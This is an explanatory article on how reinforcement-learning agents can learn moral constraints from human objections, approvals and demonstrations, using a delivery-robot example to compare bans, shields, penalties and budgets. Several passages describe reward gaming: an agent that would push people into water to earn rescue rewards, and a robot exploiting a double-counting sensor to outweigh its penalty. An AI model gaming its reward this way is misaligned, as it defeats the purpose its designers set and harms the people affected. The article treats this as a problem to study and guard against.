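# Learning Moral Constraints from Human Judgements in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks

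## Moral judgement in tasks made of many steps

Learning moral constraints from human judgements is a problem in both machine ethics, which studies how machines should behave towards people, and reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error. It concerns agents (robots or programs that choose actions) that make many small decisions in a row, such as when driving along a motorway or playing a text adventure. In reinforcement learning, each action earns a number, called the reward, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that collects more of it. The reward normally describes only the task. People nearby may object to how the agent does it, and researchers have tried to infer from people's objections, conduct and preferences which actions the agent should avoid. The resulting restrictions make up the agent's moral code.

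### The task and its return

For example, a delivery robot might have to bring a parcel from a depot to a house. It receives a reward of 20 on arrival and loses 1 for every step. It can take one of three routes, which split at the depot door.

| Route | Steps | Task return | Do people object? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Across a private garden | 4 | 20 − 4 = 16 | Yes |
| Along the street | 10 | 20 − 10 = 10 | No |
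| Around by the bypass | 16 | 20 − 16 = 4 | No |

At first, the robot has no information about the objection, only about the 20 points and the points it loses on the way.

The usual model for such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025), a master's thesis from Saarland University, writes it as a list of six items, (S, A, P, R, μ, γ). S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for that move. μ gives the probability of starting in each state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how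 the agent got there. If the garden's owner gave permission an hour ago, the model can account for that only if the state records it.

A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The task return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, up to the last step. The goal of training is a policy that maximises the expected value of G. The robot's returns in the table use γ = 1, which counts every reward in full, so the garden route's rewards of −1, −1, −1 and +19 add up to 16. A smaller γ gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, which Dargasz gives as a reasonable setting for a delivery task, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its value, compared with practically none at γ = 0.9.

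The value of a single choice is its action value Q(s, a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. At the depot door, the three possible first moves have values of 16, 10 and 4 if the robot takes the shortest route after each one. A fully trained robot will therefore always cross the garden, which is the right choice by the standard of its task.

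The task return does not reflect the owner's objection, and there are good reasons to keep it that way. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) maximises a quantity that covers only the mission, such as going quickly from A to B, and uses a separate formula in deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission) to prohibit classes of behaviour on the way. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for moral behaviour in sequential tasks, also separates the two. Alongside the reward R, it defines cost functions C₁, C₂ and so on, each with its own discounted sum. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) gives a philosophical reason for the separation. It treats morality and self-interest as independent domains, so the best action by one standard can be wrong by the other. Combining moral terms and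 task rewards in one sum could also hide a violation, since a return of 10 could come from a robot that kept to the street or from one that crossed the garden and had 6 deducted.

A moral code can only depend on facts that the state records. In Dargasz's thesis, an agent carries a package over a narrow bridge between two shores. When nobody else is present, the state only needs to contain the agent's position, and the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. When people also walk on the bridge and sometimes fall into the water, Dargasz adds each person's position and how much longer that person can stay afloat, and labels the states in which someone is on the bridge or someone is drowning. An agent that tracked only its own position could not treat an occupied bridge differently from an empty one.

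### Why steps are harder to judge than single acts

A researcher can learn what people think of a single act by describing it and asking whether it is wrong. In a sequence, a step may be wrong because of what it leads to. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a car driving through a forest. Control engineers call the states in which the car has already hit a tree the failure set. The backward reachable tube is a larger set that also includes every position and speed from which the driver can no longer avoid a tree. A car that has just entered the tube has not hit anything, so a photograph of it would show nothing wrong, even though the driver made the mistake a moment earlier. The size of the tube also depends on the vehicle, since better brakes shrink it even if the trees stay where they are.

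The delivery robot would face the same problem if the garden route began on public paving, behind a gate that locked once the robot had gone through. Nobody minds a robot on the paving, but every way forward from there crosses the lawn. If the code forbids only the lawn, the robot can enter through the gate, but must then either break the code or stand still with the parcel.

Dargasz's agent has a weakness of this kind. The component that keeps it from pushing people off the bridge checks whether the next move risks a push, but doesn't plan ahead to stay clear of people. The thesis also includes a "moral judge", a set of programmed rules that stands in for a human and corrects the agent. Its rules require the agent to stay off the bridge while anyone else is on it, so the agent's mistake is stepping onto the bridge, several moves before any collision.

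A second difficulty is that feedback may arrive long after the act that deserved it. If the garden's owner finds wheel marks in the evening and complains, the robot has by then made a hundred moves, and the complaint does not identify which move made them. Reinforcement learning has always had this problem with ordinary rewards, where it is called credit assignment. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a tiny MDP in which the agent has two actions in every state and receives a reward of 1 if it ends up in the right square. The first action alone decides whether it does, so an agent that gave each later action in a successful run an equal share of the credit would learn mostly noise.

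The robot's case is similar, because its choice at the depot door settles the route. If a learning method spread the blame for the wheel marks evenly, it would also penalise harmless actions from the same run, such as handing over the parcel. Luck also distorts what the method learns, since the robot can cross the garden while the owner is out and receive no complaint. Pignatelli and colleagues describe the general problem as telling lucky outcomes apart from those that good decisions produced. A moral code learned from people's reactions has the same problem, because people react only to what they happen to see.

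There is also some doubt about whether to judge each step or the whole course of action. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that a step can be bad locally, because it earns a negative reward, and still be good globally, because it belongs to the best policy. This is trivial for the robot, which loses a point for each step before arrival but cannot arrive without taking those steps. Moral cases are less simple. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and passes a drowning child should save the child. Breaking the promise still counts against the action, which is why an apology is due afterwards, but it does not make the action wrong overall. A person who labels single steps may therefore give answers that do not add up to their verdict on the whole run. Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that moral reasons can always be added up.

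The first of these difficulties seems the most serious for a code that consists of forbidden actions. Even an accurate list of bad acts is incomplete unless it also covers the harmless-looking steps that make a bad act unavoidable. Late feedback seems less serious because, with enough data, a learner can still trace it to its cause.

### Immoral actions and forbidden actions

An action is immoral if the people who set the standard judge it wrong, and forbidden if the agent's code rules it out in a given state or context. I(s) is the set of immoral actions in state s, and F(s) is the set of forbidden ones. Actions in I(s) but not F(s) are false negatives, which the code wrongly allows, while actions in F(s) but not I(s) are false positives, which it wrongly forbids. Learning a moral code means reducing both kinds of error.

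On its first day the robot has an empty code, which doesn't forbid crossing the garden, so the crossing is a false negative. After a complaint, the robot might learn too broad a rule, such as avoiding any route that passes in front of houses. The street then becomes a false positive, and the robot takes the bypass, which reduces its return from 10 to 4 with no benefit to anybody. False negatives affect the garden's owner, while false positives affect whoever is waiting for the parcel, so a single accuracy figure for a learned code leaves out important information about who bears its mistakes.

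One could try to close the gap by defining whatever the code forbids as immoral. That would give a clear criterion, but no way to discover that a norm was wrong. Knoks and Slavkovik find this approach in research on normative multi-agent systems, which studies how groups of artificial agents follow norms. Researchers in this field typically stipulate that certain norms are moral, then count compliance as moral behaviour.

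Knoks and Slavkovik show how odd the results can get with a problem from Abel and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (2016). An agent does not know whether the ethical thing is to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. It earns 1 for baking if baking is ethical and 3 for killing if killing is ethical, and it can ask a companion first. With even odds, asking has the highest expected value, and the 2016 paper takes this as evidence that the method finds the sensible policy. But the same policy kills three people whenever the companion answers that killing is ethical, and by the agent's reward function that is the morally best thing to do. Knoks and Slavkovik allow that the example may be partly a joke, but it still shows that an agent can satisfy its formal moral standard perfectly while all the moral content depends on where the standard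 came from.

A judge can object to an agent's behaviour even when the agent's norm is correct. Dargasz's agent had a norm against pushing people off the bridge, and training penalised it only for pushing. The judge wanted it to stay off the bridge when someone was on it. An agent that walked on carefully and touched no one obeyed the norm as training had translated it into moves, but the judge could still mark the behaviour as wrong. The correction would then be applied to the agent's list of moral reasons, which was already correct. We therefore cannot tell from an objection alone whether the fault lies in the norm or in its translation into actions.

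### Written and learned codes

A designer could also write the moral rules by hand. In *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) place existing methods on a scale from top-down, where people state the rules explicitly, to bottom-up, where the system infers them from behaviour or feedback. Written rules have the advantage that anyone can read them, a regulator can check behaviour against them, and a designer can directly include moral principles that people already hold.

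The main weakness of rules written in advance is that they leave cases out. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review that drew on 172 papers, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) found a recurring worry that designers cannot foresee every situation an autonomous agent may enter. Abel and colleagues made the same criticism in 2016 of systems that reason from fixed principles. Even when a case is foreseen, it can be hard to write a precise rule for it. Qadri and colleagues give the example of an off-road vehicle that should avoid terrain on which it would flip over, which is easy to state but hard to turn into a function that identifies such terrain. Tennant and colleagues add that people hold preferences they have never put into words, and that rules which look fine individually can contradict each other.

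The task reward alone is not enough, because it carries no information about harm done along the way. Adding a hand-written moral reward creates other problems. Dargasz considered rewarding the bridge agent for each person it rescued from the water, but rejected the idea because the agent would probably learn to push people in so that it could rescue them. In the thesis, Dargasz instead rewards the agent only when the water goes from having people in it to having none.

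Learned codes avoid some of these problems but have others. They can pick up unspoken preferences, extend to some situations nobody listed, and change when people's views change. However, Tennant and colleagues note that they need large amounts of experience, lack guarantees, are vulnerable to corrupted data, and carry the risk that an agent finds a way to score well without behaving well. The people who give the feedback may also disagree with each other. Tennant and colleagues favour hybrids, which combine explicit principles with learning.

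Learning the garden rule is arguably not worth the effort, since a designer with a map of property boundaries could write it in an afternoon. Learning is more useful for objections that no map shows, such as residents minding a robot on the pavement outside the nursery at pick-up time. In practice, few codes are learned entirely from human judgements. A designer usually decides whether the restrictions are bans, penalties or budgets, and human judgements supply the content.

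The agent receives those judgements as four kinds of evidence. An objection marks an action as wrong, and *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that* (2019) describes an early example of an agent that learns from the actions its surroundings reject. An approval marks an action as acceptable, which silence does not. A demonstration is a recorded run of the task by a person or agent assumed to respect the code, such as a driver's trip through the forest without hitting a tree. A comparison records which of two or more actions, or whole runs, a person prefers, much as people rank the outputs of language models during training.

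## Forms a code of forbidden actions can take

A designer must decide what kind of thing the code forbids, and how strictly, before this evidence can guide an agent. Two delivery robots could learn the same objection to the garden route, but if one code is stricter, one robot might never take that route while the other takes it on one delivery in four.

### What a code can forbid

The narrowest entry in a code forbids a single action in a single state, such as turning towards the garden when the robot is at the depot door. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) represents a whole code this way, with a function that assigns 1 to each acceptable state-action pair and 0 to each unacceptable one. The forbidden set F(s) contains every action assigned 0 in state s. These entries are precise, but an entry about one garden does not cover any other garden.

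A code can also forbid a state, such as being on the lawn. The agent does not choose its states directly, so a program has to translate the rule into actions by forbidding every move that leads onto the lawn. If the agent's wheels slip in wet weather, the designer must also decide whether to forbid driving along the kerb beside the lawn, since the agent could slide onto it.

A rule about a feature applies to more situations. "Never drive onto private land" covers gardens the robot has not yet seen, provided that its state records who owns the land. The robot could learn from one complaint to stay off private land throughout a town. But the learner may pick the wrong feature, as when the robot concluded that it should avoid passing in front of houses, and it would then apply the mistaken rule just as widely.

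The last option is to forbid an outcome, such as wheel marks on the lawn at the end of the day, and let the agent decide how to avoid it. The robot could then cross the lawn in dry weather, when it leaves no marks. That would satisfy an owner who cares about the grass but not one who objects to trespassing.

### Codes about acts and codes about effects

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) works out how much these options can differ. It studies planning software, which produces a list of actions that reaches a goal, and gives every action and every fact about the world a number that is negative if bad, zero if neutral and positive if good. A code about acts permits a plan if none of its actions has a negative number. Under a code about effects, permission depends on the final state and not on the actions' numbers.

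They applied several such codes to two well-known thought experiments. A runaway tram is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can pull a lever that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, she can push a big man off a footbridge, and his body will stop the tram. Each person counts for 1 if they live and −1 if they die, so in both versions the final state adds up to 4 if she acts and −4 if she does not.

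| The code permits a plan if | Pull the lever | Push the man |
| --- | --- | --- |
| no action in it is bad in itself | Permitted | Forbidden |
| no reachable final state has a higher total | Permitted | Permitted |
| skipping parts of it would not have avoided any harm in the final state | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The two codes about effects lead to different choices, but each treats the two cases alike. The code about acts distinguishes them because the three researchers gave pushing a value of −1 and pulling a value of 0. They chose these values themselves, so the example shows how the codes work but is not evidence of how people judge such cases. They also describe a rule that forbids harm as a means to the goal but tolerates it as a side effect. This rule also distinguishes the cases, because the man's death stops the tram in the second version but contributes nothing to the rescue in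 the first.

In longer tasks, a code that applies only to the final state can permit a plan that causes damage and later repairs it. Under the do-no-harm rule in the table's last row, for example, a robot could flatten a flower bed as long as it replanted the bed before finishing. Lindner and his co-authors suggest adding a fact to the model that becomes true when harm occurs and stays true afterwards.

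Codes about acts are also much easier to check. A program can read through the plan once and look up each action. For the do-no-harm rule, it may have to check every way of leaving actions out, which means 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the plan for the street route's ten steps and 65,536 for the bypass's sixteen. Lindner and colleagues prove that this problem is co-NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Checking that no better final state was reachable is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still, because the program must compare the plan with everything else the agent could have done. This is a good practical reason to write a code as a list of forbidden actions, even where people really care about the effects.

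### Allowed unless forbidden, or the reverse

In the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, Rodríguez Soto (2023) uses norms that classify actions as permitted, prohibited or obligatory. A learned code also needs a default for actions that no norm covers. If actions are allowed unless forbidden, F(s) starts empty and grows with each objection. If they are forbidden unless allowed, F(s) starts with every action and shrinks with each approval.

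The default determines which kind of error missing data produces. The robot with an empty code crossed the garden on its first day, which was a false negative. Under the reverse default, it would not have left the depot, and every harmless route would have been a false positive until someone approved it. Approvals also have to be nearly complete to be useful, because one missing step closes a whole route. If people had approved each of the street route's ten steps with an independent probability of 90%, the chance that the whole route was open would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

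That makes "allowed unless forbidden" the natural default for ordinary tasks. The case for "forbidden unless allowed" is strongest where a single mistake is intolerable. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) give the examples of a cooking robot that uses poisonous ingredients and an email assistant that writes something it never should. They point out that an agent must learn about such dangers without encountering them. An objection after the first poisoning would come too late, so a designer could combine the defaults, letting the cooking robot use any utensil nobody has complained about but only ingredients from an approved list.

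A code of forbidden actions can also express obligations, since requiring one action amounts to forbidding all the others, including waiting. But such a code may forbid every available action. Lindner and his co-authors include a rule, modelled on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that forbids any plan ending with harm that another plan would have avoided. In both tram cases, whichever plan the bystander chooses, someone dies whom another plan would have saved, so the rule forbids every plan.

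### Bans, penalties and budgets

A ban removes an action from the agent's choices, however much reward it would earn. The usual tool is a shield, a program that sits between the agent and its environment. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the shield removes the actions that would break a safety rule at every step and lets the agent choose from the rest. This amounts to a new MDP in which the forbidden actions do not exist.

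When a policy assigns probabilities to actions, the shield has to rescale them. If Z is the total probability that the policy gives to permitted actions in state s, then each permitted action a receives π(a | s) / Z and each forbidden one receives 0. Suppose a half-trained robot takes the garden with probability 0.7, the street with 0.2 and the bypass with 0.1. If the garden is forbidden, it takes the street with probability 2/3 and the bypass with probability 1/3. If no action is permitted, Z is 0 and the formula would divide by zero, so *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* adds a default policy for such states. The robot's default might be to stop and call the depot.

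A ban works from the first day of training, but it depends on an accurate code. If the code contains errors, the shield blocks good actions along with bad ones. These errors may also last a long time, because a robot that never takes the street gathers no experience that could show the ban is a mistake.

A penalty leaves the action available and subtracts an amount p from the reward for each violation. The robot prefers the street if 16 − p is less than 10, so the penalty works only if p is greater than 6. The robot has to cross the garden at least once to learn the penalty, unless it can predict it some other way.

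The threshold of 6 depends on the task reward. If the company wants faster deliveries and deducts 2 from the reward for each step instead of 1, the gap between garden and street grows from 6 to 12, and a penalty of 8 is no longer enough to deter the agent.

| Route | Return at a cost of 1 per step | Return at a cost of 2 per step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Garden, no penalty | 16 | 12 |
| Garden, penalty of 8 | 8 | 4 |
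| Street | 10 | 0 |
| Bypass | 4 | −12 |

The robot goes back to crossing the garden because of a decision about delivery times, even though nobody has changed the moral code. A ban on crossing the garden would apply in both columns.

A budget sets an upper limit on the expected number or cost of violations. It turns the MDP into a constrained MDP, which has a cost function C alongside the reward R and a limit d:

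maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R(π) is the expected task return under policy π, and J_C(π) is the expected total cost. With several norms, each can have its own cost and limit.

Suppose the budget allows an average of 0.25 garden crossings per run. If the robot takes the garden in a share q of its runs and the street in the rest, its expected return is 16q + 10(1 − q), or 10 + 6q. The highest expected return within the budget is 11.5, at q = 0.25. The robot has to choose its route at random to achieve this, because if it always took the same route, the budget would limit it to the street and a return of 10.

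The budget limits violations only on average. One run in four still crosses the garden, and the constraint allows all of those runs to cross the same garden. This may be acceptable for minor nuisances such as noise, but it seems a poor fit for acts that people regard as wrong each time they happen.

### How a multiplier enforces a budget

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises one number and has no place for a separate limit. The standard remedy is to turn the limit into a price that adjusts itself. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the usual formula, which for a single constraint is

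L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ cannot fall below 0. Training searches for the policy that maximizes L and the λ that minimizes it. In practice, it alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ, raising it if the expected cost is above d and lowering it if the cost is below d.

For the delivery robot, suppose that λ starts at 0 and changes after each round by the crossing rate minus 0.25. At first the robot always crosses, so λ rises by 0.75 a round and reaches 6 after eight rounds. At 6 the two routes are equally good. If the robot crosses once more, λ rises to 6.75 and the street becomes the better choice. The robot then takes the street for three rounds, while λ falls by 0.25 a round back to 6, and the cycle repeats. The robot now crosses in one round out of four, which is the rate the budget allows.

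The multiplier λ settles around 6, which is also the threshold for an effective penalty. A designer has to know this figure to set a fixed penalty, whereas the Lagrangian method finds it. If each step subtracts 2 from the reward, λ climbs to about 12 and the crossing rate returns to 0.25. The budget still works after the change that made the fixed penalty ineffective, although the robot exceeds its limit while λ rises.

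In this example, every mixture of garden and street has the same value at λ = 6, so the formula alone does not make the robot choose the right one. The crossing rate is correct on average over the cycle, but if a designer stopped training at an arbitrary moment, the robot would either always cross or never cross.

With d = 0, a budget, like a ban, permits no crossings. The two still differ during training because the multiplier rises only in response to violations, so the robot has to cross the garden several times before it stops.

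### Looking ahead

Banning individual actions does not solve the problem of the locking gate, where a harmless move leaves the robot with no acceptable way forward. Suppose the garden route begins with two squares of public paving behind the gate, the robot can only go forward from each, and the code forbids driving onto the lawn. The remedy is to work backwards from the square where the only available move is forbidden.

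1. Find every state that has no permitted action left. Here this is the second paving square, whose only exit leads onto the lawn.
2. Remove every action that can lead to such a state, which means the move from the first square to the second.
3. Repeat. The first square has now lost its only exit, so the move through the gate goes too.
4. Stop when nothing changes. The robot at the depot door still has the street and the bypass.

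The procedure always ends because a finite model has a finite number of actions to remove. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) states that an agent starting in a safe state will then always have at least one remaining action, and that every remaining action leads to another safe state. The removed states correspond, on a small scale, to the tube of doomed positions that Qadri and colleagues described around the trees.

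The result depends on whether waiting counts as an action. If it does, the second paving square is not a dead end, and the procedure leaves the gate open. The robot would then stand there forever with the parcel without breaking the code. To prevent this, the designer must either require that the house remain reachable or not count waiting as an action.

Chance creates a further difficulty, because "can lead to" covers even very unlikely events. If the robot has a 1% chance of slipping onto the lawn somewhere along the street, a strict look-ahead removes the street and sends every delivery round the bypass. Probabilistic shields avoid this by setting a limit on risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates the idea in small grid worlds. In one of them, the agent has a 0.1 probability of sliding off course on slippery tiles beside lava. The paper's software generates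 a model of the grid, calculates the risk of every action in every state and hides the unsafe actions from the agent at each training step.

All this requires a model of the world, and streets, unlike grids, don't come with one. The agent can instead use a simulator that plays out possible futures from the current state, or learn a model from experience. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an earlier system that looks 15 steps ahead in a learned model, and extends that system with a component that estimates the danger beyond the last simulated step. To show why a shield needs to look far ahead, the paper gives the example of a robot among vats of acid. If the shield looks too few steps ahead, it detects the danger only once the robot can no longer avoid falling in.

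*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the designer knows which moves are possible but not how likely they are. The agent estimates the probabilities as it explores and updates its shield to match. The horizon mattered here too. In the paper's crossroads environment, the agent preferred a route that earned more but was less safe when the horizon was 75 steps or fewer. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) starts with no model and infers one from the agent's own runs. This reduced violations, but such a shield cannot offer the same guarantee as one built from a correct model, because the agent has to gather experience first.

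### Blocking an action or outweighing it

Leike and colleagues argued in 2018 that blocking an action can be more effective than attaching a large negative reward to it, because an agent may make up for the negative reward with larger rewards later. They were thinking in particular of reward hacking, where an agent exploits a fault in the way its reward is calculated.

Such a fault could easily make the delivery robot's penalty too small. If a sensor at the end of the garden counted each parcel twice, the garden route would earn 40 − 4 = 36, which is 26 points more than the street route. If the designer had measured the original gap of 6 and set a penalty of 8, or even 20, the robot would still cross the lawn every day. Leike and his co-authors add that errors in the agent's model of the world could make the problem worse, since the agent may act to get a large reward that it wrongly expects.

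Their paper is a research proposal and reports no experiment on this point. It names the main drawback of blocking as the burden on people, who must understand which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes. In the gate example, somebody must know that the paving leads to the lawn, or supply a model from which a program can work it out. A penalty on the lawn would spare people that effort, because the agent would gradually learn in training to connect the penalty with the gate, though only after some crossings. For domains too complicated for people to judge, Leike and his co-authors suggest that other trained agents could help, which moves part of the burden to whoever checks those agents.

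Rodríguez Soto's thesis defends the opposite approach, which keeps moral considerations in the reward but calculates how much weight they need. In its introductory example, an agent earns 10 for reaching its destination fast and 5 for reaching it slowly. It also receives a moral reward of 1 for taking a piece of rubbish to the bin on the way and −1 for throwing it at someone. With a weight w on the moral reward, the agent prefers the bin if 5 + w > 10 − w, so any w above 2.5 is enough.

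The thesis proves that such a weight exists whenever a single policy achieves the best possible score both for obeying the norms and for doing praiseworthy things. There are finitely many fixed policies, and raising w eventually makes each unethical one score worse than an ethical one, so the designer needs a w large enough to do this for all of them. To find it, the algorithm computes the policies that are best for at least one value of w, picks out the ethical policy among them, and solves for the weight at which that policy beats the others.

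Rodríguez Soto tested this in the Public Civility Game, a small grid in which rubbish blocks an agent's path. The agent receives a reward of 20 for reaching its goal and −1 for every other step. It loses 10 moral points for throwing the rubbish at a second agent and gains 10 for putting it in the bin. Three policies were each best for some weight on the moral points.

| Policy | Task value | Norm value | Praise value | Best when w is |
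| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Throws the rubbish aside | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Obeys the norm but ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

With the weight set to 0.71, an ordinary learning algorithm learned to use the bin. The designers chose the moral rewards themselves, so the test shows that the method enforces a given standard, but not whether people share that standard.

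This does not refute Leike and his co-authors, because the theorem assumes that the designer knows the rewards and that they don't change. If every task reward in the civility game doubled, the thresholds would double too. A weight of 0.71 would then give the second policy the highest total, and the agent would leave the rubbish out of the bin. The designer could recompute the weight after a known change, but would have no reason to do so after an unnoticed fault. The guarantee in the thesis also excludes most large tasks, because it covers only tabular methods, which store a separate value for each state and action. Deep learning algorithms come with no proof that they find the best policy.

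Choosing an enormous weight to be safe can also make the robot give up a lot of reward to avoid rare slips. The street has a 1% chance of a slip onto the lawn, so a penalty of p reduces its expected return to 10 − 0.01p, which falls below the bypass's 4 once p exceeds 600. The robot then takes the bypass. Under Rodríguez Soto's definition this is the right choice, because the ethical policy is the one with the best moral score, and the bypass has no slips. But in a thousand deliveries, the robot would avoid about ten slips and lose 6,000 points, which some owners might think excessive.

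One advantage of his approach over bans is that a designer who controls only the rewards can still influence agents built by someone else, without access to how they learn or choose. When the designer controls the agent and people can say in advance which actions are unacceptable, a ban seems safer because it does not depend on getting the task reward right.

### Constraints in training since 2025

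Girgis and colleagues report that developers who fine-tune large models commonly set the weights of different goals by hand and keep them fixed. If one of those goals is avoiding harm, its weight works like a penalty. Some researchers propose budgets instead. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a constrained objective that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023 for language models. Each whole answer counts as an action, and the goal is to make answers as helpful as possible while keeping their expected harmfulness below a threshold. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the less safe one, and a second model learns from these comparisons to score the harmfulness of any answer.

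The budget is partly a practical compromise. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) starts with the stricter requirement that every possible answer stay below the limit, but replaces it with a limit on the expected cost because the stricter version is too hard to solve with neural networks. A model that meets this limit can still occasionally give a seriously harmful answer if its other answers are mild enough.

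*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that the Lagrangian method does not guarantee an answer that is both safe and optimal, and replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only to the excess over the threshold. For the delivery robot, any such penalty above 6 would lead to exactly 0.25 crossings per run, with no cycling. However, if each step cost 2, the penalty would have to exceed 12, so the designer again has to know how much the robot gains by crossing. This method also controls only the average number of crossings.

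A budget can also apply after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and sets the multiplier by solving a problem with one unknown. In its most successful version, the model writes several answers and a program picks the one with the best balance of helpfulness and harm. This version performed almost as well as methods that retrain the model.

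Girgis and his co-authors trained a model with 3 billion parameters to plan driving routes in NAVSIM, a simulation benchmark built from recorded traffic scenes. They set a target of 99% compliance with each of three rules: avoid collisions that are the car's fault, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction. In the first test stage, which uses real scenes, compliance reached 95.7%, 92.8% and 98.9% respectively. In the second, which uses synthetic scenes, it was 85.3%, 83.0% and 89.7%. An agent trained to meet a stated budget may therefore still miss it by a wide margin.

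The constraints still raised the benchmark's overall score in the first stage, from 0.651 before this training to 0.774, although the score for progress along the route fell from 0.836 to 0.796. Girgis and colleagues also tried a reward that dropped to zero whenever the car broke any rule, and the overall score fell to 0.612. They attribute this to lost information, since the agent cannot tell a slightly better attempt from a worse one once the reward is zero.

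They describe that reward as a hard constraint, but unlike a shield, it did not block any actions. The car could still leave the road, and training only withheld the reward afterwards. The result is evidence against using drastic penalties to teach, but it does not show whether removing the forbidden actions would have worked better. Removing them would have required a program that could recognise a forbidden manoeuvre before the car began it.

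## Learning the code from people's objections and approvals

A program must recognise a forbidden action in time to block it. Researchers can train such a program on the reactions of people who watch the agent, usually by repeating four steps.

1. The agent takes an action, or proposes one and waits.
2. A person who is watching objects, approves or stays silent.
3. A learning program uses the reaction to update its model of forbidden actions.
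4. The model restricts what the agent does next. Once it predicts the person's reactions well enough, the person leaves and the model takes over.

If the delivery robot proposes to cross the garden, the owner can refuse and the lawn stays intact. If the robot crosses without asking, the owner can only complain, so the robot learns from a violation that has already happened.

### Updating on an objection

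Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that the garden is forbidden. People who see it cross object with probability 0.8 if the garden is forbidden and 0.05 if it is not, since a few people complain about anything. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability after one objection:

P(forbidden | objection) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.80

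The robot then starts from 0.80 when the next reaction arrives.

| What the robot has observed | Probability that the garden is forbidden |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 0.20 |
| One objection | 0.80 |
| Two objections | 0.985 |
| One crossing that people watched in silence | 0.05 |

A single objection has such a large effect because people are 16 times as likely to object if the garden is forbidden. The figure for two objections assumes they are independent. If the same irritable neighbour complains twice, the second complaint should count for much less.

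The designer also has to choose the probability at which the robot stops crossing. At a threshold of 0.5, one early objection is enough to stop it. Even if nobody really minds, there is a 5% chance that the first crossing anyone sees leads to a ban, and the robot then gathers no evidence against the ban.

### Silence when nobody is watching

Silence is evidence that an action is permitted only if someone was there to object. Suppose the robot crosses the garden five times at night, unseen, but counts each crossing as if people had watched without objecting. Its probability that crossing is forbidden falls from 0.2 to about 0.0001. When the owner sees the robot and objects, the probability rises to only 0.002, and it takes four objections to exceed 0.5. If the robot had ignored the night crossings, the first objection would have raised the probability to 0.80.

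The remedy is to include the probability w that someone was watching. The probability of silence is then 1 − 0.8w if the garden is forbidden and 1 − 0.05w if it is not. At w = 0 both equal 1, so silence doesn't change the robot's probability that the garden is forbidden. At w = 0.1, one crossing met with silence lowers that probability only from 0.20 to 0.19. An explicit approval avoids the problem because someone must have seen the crossing to approve it.

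*DQN-TAMER* (2018) made a similar point about feedback in general. It added random gaps to the feedback and a time after which the person stopped giving any. Earlier algorithms learned less well once the feedback ended, while the paper's own method was less affected.

### Blocking actions in Atari games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested the loop on three Atari games, with agents that had to propose every action. A person watched each frame of a slowed-down game. If a proposed action was unacceptable, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker then supervised the rest of the training at full speed.

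Saunders and Sastry did the watching themselves, and the team decided what counted as a catastrophe, such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. The test therefore shows how well a network can copy a person's blocking decisions, but those decisions were not moral ones.

For Pong, the person labelled about 20,000 observations, including 120 attempted catastrophes. Agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight, but with the Blocker they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, the rate fell from one death every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

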